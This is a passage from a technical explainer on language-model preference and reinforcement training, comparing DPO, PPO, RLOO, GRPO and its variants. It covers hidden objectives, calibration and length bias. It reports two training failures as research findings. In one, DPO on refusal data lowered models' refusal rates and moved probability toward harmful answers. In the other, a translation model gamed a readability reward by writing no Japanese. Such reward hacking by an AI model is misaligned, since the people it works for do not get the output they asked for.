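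In practice, PPO often does somewhat better than DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained the same base models with each method on the same preference data. PPO scored an average of 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Xu and colleagues identified large batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model as important settings for PPO, and then found that it did better in all their experiments. Both methods use the same human preferences in these comparisons, but PPO also uses a reward model's scores for thousands of new answers. The gap therefore reflects the whole procedure, including how well the reward model generalizes.

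### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also lower the probability of the answers people prefer. Its loss depends on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse.

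This can't happen in a small step if every answer has its own adjustable score, as in the three-answer example. DPO then raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one by the same amount, which always makes the preferred answer more likely. But a language model computes a token's score by multiplying a vector for that token by a hidden vector that summarizes the text so far, so changing the hidden vector changes every token's score at once.

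Suppose the token vectors have a single component measuring negativity, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. If the data prefers "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden vector toward less negativity. A move of one unit lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises that of "Yes" by 1. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. DPO also changes the token vectors, which can help "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

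Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability increased most.

Their safety experiment shows why this can matter. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each unsafe request in a set, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. DPO then trained the model to prefer refusals, but the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate on held-out requests dropped similarly. For Gemma-2B-IT, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO was often lowering the probability of one refusal to favor another, and some of that probability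 went to harmful answers.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The training answers came from the model itself, so unfamiliar data can't explain the failure. But they were fixed before training began, so DPO had no way to respond as harmful answers became more likely. PPO would have sampled some of those harmful answers and could have made them less likely again, if its reward model scored them correctly.

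## Scoring answers against others in the same group

If each answer's reward depends on that answer alone, GRPO's subtraction of the group mean gives an advantage that differs from RLOO's only by being smaller by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the training objective.

### The objective behind the division

Suppose a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. The rewards then have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a very large group, every answer to the prompt has this same divisor, so the division multiplies the prompt's whole gradient by one number:

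$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).
$$

The first equality is the ordinary policy gradient, since $p$ is the prompt's expected reward. The second follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. RLOO therefore increases the average of $p$ over prompts, while GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive the GRPO result.

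GRPO weights a small improvement at success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.95$. Raising a prompt's success rate from 45% to 50% adds 0.10 to GRPO's objective, and raising it from 5% to 10% adds 0.19, although each adds 0.05 to expected reward.

This division can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose one policy solves each of two prompts 10% of the time, and another solves one of them 22% of the time and the other never. The second has the higher average reward (0.11 against 0.10), but the first has the higher GRPO objective (0.64 against 0.49). When success rates are high, the objective can instead favor the less balanced policy. Solving both prompts 90% of the time gives more average reward than solving one always and the other 75% of the time, but its GRPO objective is lower (2.50 against 2.62). The division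 gives extra weight to improvements on prompts the model rarely solves and on prompts it almost always solves.

Other ways of weighting answers also have hidden objectives. Davis and Recht derive two more, one for dividing by the variance and one for rejection sampling, which averages the update over only the correct answers. The objectives below hold for large groups.

| Method | Quantity averaged over prompts | Weight at $p=0.05$ | at 0.5 | at 0.95 |
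| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No division (RLOO) | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Divide by variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice matters much. All four quantities rise with $p$, so a model flexible enough to solve every prompt has the same optimum under each of them, and with a single prompt, maximizing any of them is the same problem. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the old debate over loss functions for classifiers, where the best choice varies by task, and they see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$. Their argument doesn't cover a less flexible model that has to trade one prompt against another, or a run that stops before reaching the optimum. They acknowledge that the choice may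 affect how training proceeds.

Zichen Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO in 2025, called the uneven weighting a question-level difficulty bias and removed the division. DeepSeek-V3.2 also dropped the division, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

### Groups of eight

Real groups are small, and the weights in a small group depend on how many of its answers happened to be correct. For eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1:

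| Correct answers | RLOO advantage: correct, wrong | GRPO advantage: correct, wrong | RLOO push | GRPO push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | +1.00, −0.14 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.57, −0.57 | +1.00, −1.00 | 0.286 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.14, −1.00 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0.125 | 0.33 |

The last two columns show how strongly the group as a whole pushes the model from its wrong answers toward its correct ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that under GRPO this strength equals the group's standard deviation. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it is proportional to the variance.

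A group with one success gets a smaller total push than an evenly split group. The lone success has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for each success in the even split, but there is only one such answer. GRPO narrows the gap by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which RLOO does not do. A group with one success gets 66% of the push of an even split under GRPO and 44% under RLOO.

Small groups also limit the extra weight. The formula $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero, but Davis and Recht's exact expression for finite groups never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight answers. For a group of that size, the weight is about 2.5 at $p = 0.05$ and about 1.9 at $p = 0.5$. The harder prompt therefore counts 1.3 times as much as the easier one, compared with 2.3 times under the large-group formula. Implementations also add a small constant to the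 standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings the objective closer to plain $p$.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total push without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

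In the simulation, each of 6,000 prompts had a success rate controlled by a single adjustable number, with starting rates taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. This shows the direction of the effect but probably overstates its size. GRPO divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is never above 0.5 for 0/1 rewards. This at least doubles every update, so some of GRPO's lead may come from taking bigger steps. In a language model, an update for one prompt also affects others.

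### When all the answers earn the same reward

A group of eight answers gives no reward signal if they are all right or all wrong. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is 66% when $p = 0.05$. The average over Big-Math is 44%, and even groups of 64 would leave 17% of prompts without a signal. DAPO discards such groups and samples replacements.

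Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that the groups that remain are not typical. A mixed group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so its mean, which serves as the baseline, is at least 0.125. If the true success rate is 0.05, the baseline is too high in every mixed group. They prove that, on average, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. At $p = 0.05$, before any division, a correct answer's average advantage in a mixed group is 0.83, compared with 0.95 if the baseline were exactly $p$.

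Nearly all of that gap comes from the harmless factor of 7/8, which RLOO doesn't have. The effect of selecting mixed groups is clearer in the wrong answers to the same prompt, whose average advantage is −0.145 instead of the −0.05 it would be with a baseline of $p$.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix the estimates, because the standard deviation comes from the same selected groups. With the exact mean and standard deviation for $p = 0.05$, a correct answer would have a normalized advantage of 4.36, but a group of eight can give at most 2.65. Yang and colleagues propose adjusting each advantage with a running estimate of the prompt's difficulty, and report better scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

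The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so whether the selection also biases it depends on what replaces them. If the code replaces them with other prompts drawn at random, the expected update gets larger but keeps its direction. If it samples the same prompt again until the answers disagree, it divides that prompt's weight by the chance that a group's answers disagree. In groups of eight, the weight then triples at $p = 0.05$ and hardly changes at $p = 0.5$, a larger distortion than the standard deviation causes.

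### Learning to forecast

In the cases so far, dividing by the group's standard deviation has changed how much each prompt counts but not which answer to a prompt is best, because the checker always gives the same answer the same reward. The reward for a forecast also depends on what happens. "70% chance of rain" scores well on a wet day and badly on a dry one, so the group's standard deviation depends on the outcome as well as on the prompt.

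In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested what this does on a task where the model states the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecast of $\hat p$ earned $\log\hat p$ if the event occurred and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it didn't. Expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, so any algorithm that maximizes expected reward should train the model to forecast that probability.

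They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each question had one outcome drawn with that probability. The minimal "language model" produced a single token representing a probability from 0.01 to 0.99, and had a separate adjustable number for every combination of category and token. They trained it with PPO, RLOO, GRPO, and GRPO without the division.

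Standard GRPO produced forecasts of 1% for every category whose true probability was below one half and 99% for every category above it. The other three algorithms produced forecasts close to the true probabilities.

The second experiment used Qwen3-4B and real biological data. The model was given a list of 15 genes from a pattern of gene activity and had to estimate the chance that lowering the activity of one other gene would strongly affect that pattern. The outcomes came from a large laboratory screen, with equal numbers of strong and weak effects. The researchers trained the model on four answers per question and tested it on genes it had not seen.

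| | GRPO | GRPO without division | RLOO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated data: calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Simulated data: ranking score | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Simulated data: accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gene data: calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Gene data: ranking score | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gene data: accuracy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

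Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bins of forecasts. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Accuracy counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it does not detect the problem at all.

This is unusually clean evidence that an algorithm can change what a model learns from a fixed reward. The two versions of GRPO differ only in the division, and removing it fixed the calibration in both experiments. Clipping wasn't responsible in the simulation, where the results hardly changed between one update per batch and ten, or between a normal clipping bound of 0.2 and a very tight one of 0.001.

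The gene result looks worse than it might be in practice because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late step as the others. Its reward on validation data had begun falling early in training, and they wanted to see where it was heading. Someone who kept the checkpoint with the best validation reward would have stopped sooner. Still, an algorithm that was maximizing this reward should not have kept lowering it.

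### Why the forecasts become extreme

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and a group contains two forecasts, 65% and 75%. The higher forecast earns 0.14 more reward if the event happens and 0.34 less if it doesn't. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the gain and the loss almost cancel, so without the division the two forecasts score about equally on average, as they should.

The division removes the size of the difference, so the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the outcome. The 75% forecast is better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$. In a group with forecasts of 85% and 95%, the 95% forecast would also average +0.4, even though both are too high.

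Larger groups behave similarly when their forecasts are close together. If the event happens, a forecast's normalized advantage is the number of standard deviations it is above the group's average forecast, and if the event doesn't happen, the sign flips. Averaging over outcomes multiplies this number by $2p - 1$, where $p$ is now the event's true probability. That factor is positive when $p$ is above one half, so training keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 99%, and negative when $p$ is below one half, so training keeps lowering the forecast until it reaches 1%.

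*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in any task, GRPO with groups of two favors answers based on how often they beat others, regardless of the size of the reward difference. Suppose one answer earns 10 points 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, and another always earns 1. The risky answer earns four times as much on average, but it loses 60% of the comparisons, so GRPO with groups of two trains the model to give the safe one.

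Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. In large groups, the division makes the model learn as if the true probabilities were

$$
\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j},
$$

where $q_k$ is the real probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when $k$ happens. (The formula leaves out the small constant in the divisor.) With the logarithmic reward and forecasts clustered around a true probability of 70%, the effective target is about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target has moved to 93%.

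The distortion can make a forecast too flat as well as overconfident. If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and rewards vary twice as much when the first one happens, the effective target is 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Other reward spreads can move probability from one unlikely outcome to another. The target is correct only when all the spreads are equal.

Ye and colleagues found overconfidence in practice when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search news archives and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They compared training with and without the division for two rewards, the logarithmic reward and the Brier score, which is based on squared error. With both rewards, the division made the probabilities progressively worse, while the accuracy of the model's top choice stayed about the same. The damage was mostly in calibration,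 and the forecasts were too extreme. The effect therefore appears in a large model that gathers its own evidence as well as in a table of adjustable numbers.

### Several rewards added together

Designers often score an answer on several goals and add the rewards together before GRPO normalizes them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most within a group then dominates the advantage. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

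Researchers trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for translation quality and another for readability. The readability reward varied more than the translation reward. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing no Japanese at all. One of its outputs, a simplified English sentence, received a readability score of 0.99.

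MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so every reward has about the same influence. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the starting model. These are the results for Llama:

| | Translation quality | Readability | Sum | Preferred to starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
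| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

Ichihara and colleagues describe GRPO's behavior as reward hacking caused by how it handles several objectives. The column of sums suggests a simpler explanation. GRPO's objective was to increase the sum, and it reached the highest sum with all three starting models, but the sum was a poor measure of translation quality. Dr. GRPO has the same weakness because dropping the division doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group. MO-GRPO helps because it changes the relative weights of the rewards, which a designer could also do by hand with enough trial and error.

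The division causes a separate problem when rewards are added. Liu and colleagues consider a group of two answers that can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the same pair of advantages, so an answer that satisfies both requirements gets no more credit than one that satisfies only one. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, adds the resulting advantages, and then rescales the sums over the whole batch.

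Removing the division was not enough in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. In five runs, GRPO without the division learned to make correct calls about as well as GDPO did but failed to learn the format. A likely reason is that when all the answers to a prompt tie on correctness and differ only in format, the division scales that small difference up to the same spread as a large one. Without the division, the format reward has little influence because the correctness reward has six times its range.

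### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Subtracting the mean is harmless only if an answer doesn't affect the baseline used to judge it. Some newer rewards break this condition. A reward for variety, for example, might give an answer extra points for differing from the rest of its group. Changing that answer also changes the other answers' rewards, which changes the baseline.

The variety bonus has no effect in a group of two. In the three-answer example, suppose each correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 1 if the other answer in the pair is different. If the model samples both correct answers, each gets 2. If it samples the first one twice, each copy gets 1. The two rewards are equal in either case, so every advantage is zero, and training doesn't favor the varied pair over the repeated one.

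*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives how subtracting the group mean changes the gradient when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. The correct gradient credits an answer with its own reward plus its effect on the total reward of the others. Subtracting the mean of a group of $G$ answers instead credits it with its own reward *minus* $1/(G-1)$ times that effect, so an answer gets credit for lowering the rewards of the rest of its group. For a bonus based on comparing pairs of answers, GRPO keeps only a fraction $(G-2)/(2(G-1))$ of the intended strength. This fraction is zero for two answers, 1/3 for four, 3/7 for eight, and always less than one half.

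The main experiment used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would reproduce the country's mix of opinions. An answer's reward was twice the share of people in that country who chose the same option, minus the fraction of the other answers in the group that chose it. The average reward is highest when the model matches the real shares exactly.

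Suppose 60% of people say yes and 40% say no. In a group of two, identical answers tie. When the answers differ, "yes" always wins, with a reward of 1.2 against 0.8 for "no". By Gao and colleagues' formula, a model trained with GRPO ends up answering "yes" 100% of the time with groups of two, 80% with groups of four and 73% with groups of eight. With an infinitely large group, the share would still be 70%, above the 60% of people who say yes.

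The trained models behaved as the theory predicted. Squared error against the real opinion shares was 0.20 before training. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49, and on 97% of the test questions at least nine in ten of the model's answers agreed with each other. With groups of four and eight, the error ended at 0.18. These runs subtracted the group mean but left out the division. Adding the division gave an error of 0.51 with groups of two, so subtracting the mean caused the increase here.

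Gao and colleagues propose a correction, Team-GRPO, that credits each answer in proportion to how much it changes the group's average reward. It reduced the error to between 0.07 and 0.08 at all three group sizes. REINFORCE, with a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, had an error of 0.13, so using the other answers as the baseline without the correction was worse than not using them.

Another test used open-ended requests, with a reward that multiplied an answer's quality by a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. The starting model gave 4.3 distinct answers in ten attempts. After GRPO training with groups of two it gave 2.7, and after Team-GRPO training 4.6. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. GRPO's first answers scored higher for quality than Team-GRPO's (9.04 against 8.51), because in groups of two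 GRPO was effectively training on quality alone. Increasing the reward's weight on variety made GRPO's answers more alike.

For simple variety bonuses, a designer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight, but nothing works with groups of two. For the product of quality and difference, no single multiplier works at any group size. This dependence on group size is awkward because people usually choose the size to fit their computing budget and wouldn't expect it to change what the model learns.

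### The case for normalizing

One practical advantage of the division is that the scale of the reward no longer matters, so a checker that gives 0 or 100 produces the same updates as one that gives 0 or 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that for 0/1 rewards in large groups, the normalized advantages have an average square of exactly 1 at every success rate. This makes it easier to choose a learning rate that suits the whole run.

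Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a more specific defense. A gradient describes the objective only near the current weights. Where the objective curves sharply, a large step can overshoot, so a standard rule in optimization is to make the step inversely proportional to the curvature. In a simplified setting, they prove that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times its reward variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that prompt. Curvature is therefore low for prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and training can safely take the larger steps on them that dividing by the standard deviation produces.

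GRPO has a better guarantee than REINFORCE on how fast training approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A single prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when the model solves it less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. Both guarantees are upper limits, so the better one doesn't prove that training is faster. In experiments on mathematics problems, normalizing by prompt helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no measurable difference at 7 billion.

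Their proof also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so that learning one prompt never helps or hurts another. Ge and colleagues measured this and found it roughly true for much of training, though less so toward the end. Under this assumption, changing the prompts' weights can only change how fast the model learns each one, so the proof doesn't cover the trade-offs in which $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ and $p$ favor different policies.

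Another argument is that rare successes deserve extra weight because they show the model something it can barely do. Bay and Yearick's simulation partly supports this, but the division gives the same extra weight to prompts the model solves 95% of the time. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze a version that multiplies each GRPO advantage by the share of wrong answers in the group. In large groups, this version gives prompts a weight of 4.4 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.23 at $p = 0.95$, so it favors only hard prompts.

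Dividing all the advantages in a batch by one shared standard deviation also keeps their scale stable without reweighting prompts. In forecasting, this avoids most of the distortion too, because a large batch contains many outcomes and no single one has much effect on the divisor.

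## How answer length enters the update

GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long, so training penalizes each token of the short answer ten times as much. If both answers are correct, with an advantage of +1, training reinforces each token of the short one ten times as much. The division therefore favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

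Liu, Chen and colleagues described this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed Dr. GRPO to remove it. The plain policy gradient does not divide by answer length, so every token gets the full advantage however long the answer is.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer answer also has more terms in the sum, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. They are right about the size of the loss. But the choice between a short and a long answer can depend on a single token, such as the one that starts a second check of the result, and that token gets less weight in the longer answer.

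### Which effect is stronger

The two effects pull average length in opposite directions. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), hard training problems make answers longer because the model gets most of them wrong, and this continues until it can solve most of them.

A small calculation shows that this prediction depends on the update rule. Suppose a model gives 100-token and 1,000-token answers equally often, and both are correct with probability $p$. There are then four kinds of answer, each with its own adjustable score. When $p$ is low, wrong answers are common but each has only a small negative advantage, while the few correct answers have large positive ones. Under natural gradient ascent, the two effects cancel exactly, and average length initially stays the same at every value of $p$. Exact gradient ascent gives the more common kind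 of answer more influence. Average length then starts to change at a rate proportional to

$$
p\,(1-p)\,(1-2p),
$$

which is positive when most answers are wrong and negative when most are correct. The usual prediction is therefore plausible but not guaranteed. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, also expect low accuracy to lengthen answers, but they consider the effect mild in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance.

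### Openings that several answers share

Unequal weights also keep the updates to a shared opening from canceling. The gradient of an opening token's log-probability is the same in every answer that shares it, so the total push on the token, as Fontana and colleagues show, is the sum of the answers' advantages, each multiplied by that answer's weight. With GRPO's length division, this is proportional to

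$$
\sum_i \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}.
$$

Four answers might open the same way, two correct with advantage +1 and two wrong with advantage −1. If the correct answers have 100 tokens each and the wrong ones 1,000, the advantages divided by answer length sum to +0.018, and training makes the opening more likely. Swapping the lengths changes the sum to −0.018, so training makes the opening less likely.

The sign can also be wrong for an opening that only some of the answers share. Suppose two correct answers of 1,000 tokens and one wrong answer of 100 tokens begin with the same sentence, and the other wrong answer begins differently. The three advantages add up to +1, so the shared sentence should become more likely. The length weights change the sum to $0.001 + 0.001 - 0.01 = -0.008$, so the sentence becomes less likely. This matters most for openings the model is still unsure about, since a token with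 a probability near 1 hardly changes. Fontana and colleagues derive the effect mathematically but don't measure its size in a trained model.

### Baselines under length weights

Length weights also break the argument that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, writes the average update with baseline $b$ as

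$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{|y|}\right] - b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right].
$$

The first term favors answers with a high reward per token. The second favors long answers, especially when the baseline is high. If the baseline is the current average reward, as in GRPO, it changes along with the policy. Schwab proves that dividing by length then usually produces an update that is not the gradient of any function, so GRPO generally has no objective. Dividing by the standard deviation does leave GRPO with an objective, though a different one.

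The average update can even make the model less accurate. In Schwab's example, a model has three possible answers and is right 90% of the time:

| Answer | Length | Probability | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 100 | 0.1 | −0.0019 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 0.1 | +0.0090 |
| Correct, long | 100 | 0.8 | −0.0071 |

The wrong answer's score falls, but the long correct answer's score falls much further. Since the long correct answer has most of the probability, this drop makes both other answers more likely, including the wrong one. With these probabilities, accuracy falls whenever the short answer is less than about 1/33 as long as the others. Such extreme differences are probably uncommon among correct answers to one prompt. This failure occurs only when answers with the same reward differ in length. A difference in length between correct and wrong answers is not enough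 to cause it.

Natural gradient ascent would raise accuracy in this example, provided each answer's probability can change freely. The damage may also be temporary. In a simulated branching process, reward fell at first under length-normalized training, then recovered and overtook the reward from training without length normalization.

### Three ways to average the loss

DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each answer's length, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. The table gives the weight of each token when a group contains a correct answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000, with advantages of +1 and −1 and a maximum of 3,000 tokens.

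| Averaging | Divisor | Token in correct answer | Token in wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per answer (GRPO) | 2 × answer length | +0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | 1,100 | +0.00091 | −0.00091 |
| By a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 2 × 3,000 | +0.00017 | −0.00017 |

DAPO's rule removes the length preference within a group and makes the updates to an opening that every answer in the group shares cancel. It still weights prompts unequally, because a group with 11,000 tokens has a divisor ten times as large as a group with 1,100. Prompts that produce long answers, often the hard ones, therefore get less weight per token. Dr. GRPO uses the same constant divisor for every prompt, and its value affects only the size of the update.

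*DAPO* (2025) argues for averaging the loss over all tokens. It says that per-answer averaging makes it harder to learn from good long answers, and that it also penalizes gibberish and repetition in bad long answers too weakly, which lets length and entropy grow. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that DAPO's loss produces longer answers than GRPO's, but not necessarily more accurate ones. It suggests that answers grow longer because the model is rewarded at every token. That explanation doesn't fit the algorithm, because all tokens of an answer share one advantage and adding tokens doesn't increase the reward.

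Comparisons of complete DAPO and GRPO systems can't settle this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists four changes that DAPO makes to GRPO, one of which changes the reward by penalizing overlong answers.

Some researchers see averaging over all tokens as biased too. In an example from *DCPO* (2025), a 500-token answer has an advantage of 1 and a 1,500-token answer has an advantage of 0.5. The longer answer contributes more to the loss, 0.375 against 0.25, despite its smaller advantage. But the plain policy gradient also gives the longer answer a larger contribution, because its log-probability has three times as many terms. The proposed fix, averaging within each answer, brings back GRPO's preference for short correct answers and long wrong ones.

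In *Balanced Aggregation*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism. When wrong answers are longer than correct ones, they contribute more tokens and so dominate the loss. As evidence, they show that the loss stays well above zero under this rule and close to zero under per-answer averaging. In the two-answer example above, DAPO's loss would be +0.82, but Dr. GRPO's would also be positive, at +0.15, so a positive loss doesn't prove that the gradient is biased. The imbalance may still make updates noisier.

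Their alternative averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. They compared the three rules with the rest of the DAPO algorithm unchanged, using groups of 16 answers and 500 training steps. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics and coding benchmarks at the end of training:

| Training data and model | Per answer | Over all tokens | Balanced |
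| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that averaging over all tokens suits the Qwen2.5 model, whose answers vary more in length, and that per-answer averaging suits the Qwen3 model, whose wrong answers are much longer than its correct ones. The final scores support only part of this, since per-answer averaging also finished ahead on one of the two Qwen2.5 datasets. Most of the gaps are small enough that chance could explain them. The results still suggest that no single rule is best for every model, even though Dr. GRPO's rule has the best theoretical justification.

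### The Dr. GRPO experiments

Zichen Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. At first, reward and answer length rose together under both algorithms. When the reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five test benchmarks, the two trained models had similar accuracy, but the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter. With a Llama-3.2-3B model, GRPO also increased both accuracy and length, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented the increase in length.

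Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by length, so these runs don't isolate the effect of dividing by length. But the wrong answers follow the pattern expected from the length bias, and dividing by the standard deviation scales all answers to the same prompt by the same factor.

Zichen Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight GPUs. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, and its average over the five benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 51.4%. This is weak evidence for the new loss, because they compared the result with models from other projects instead of a matching GRPO run, and AIME has only 30 problems. The starting model also averaged 38.2% when given the bare question instead of the training prompt format, so nearly half the rise in the average was possible without training.

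### Length in PPO

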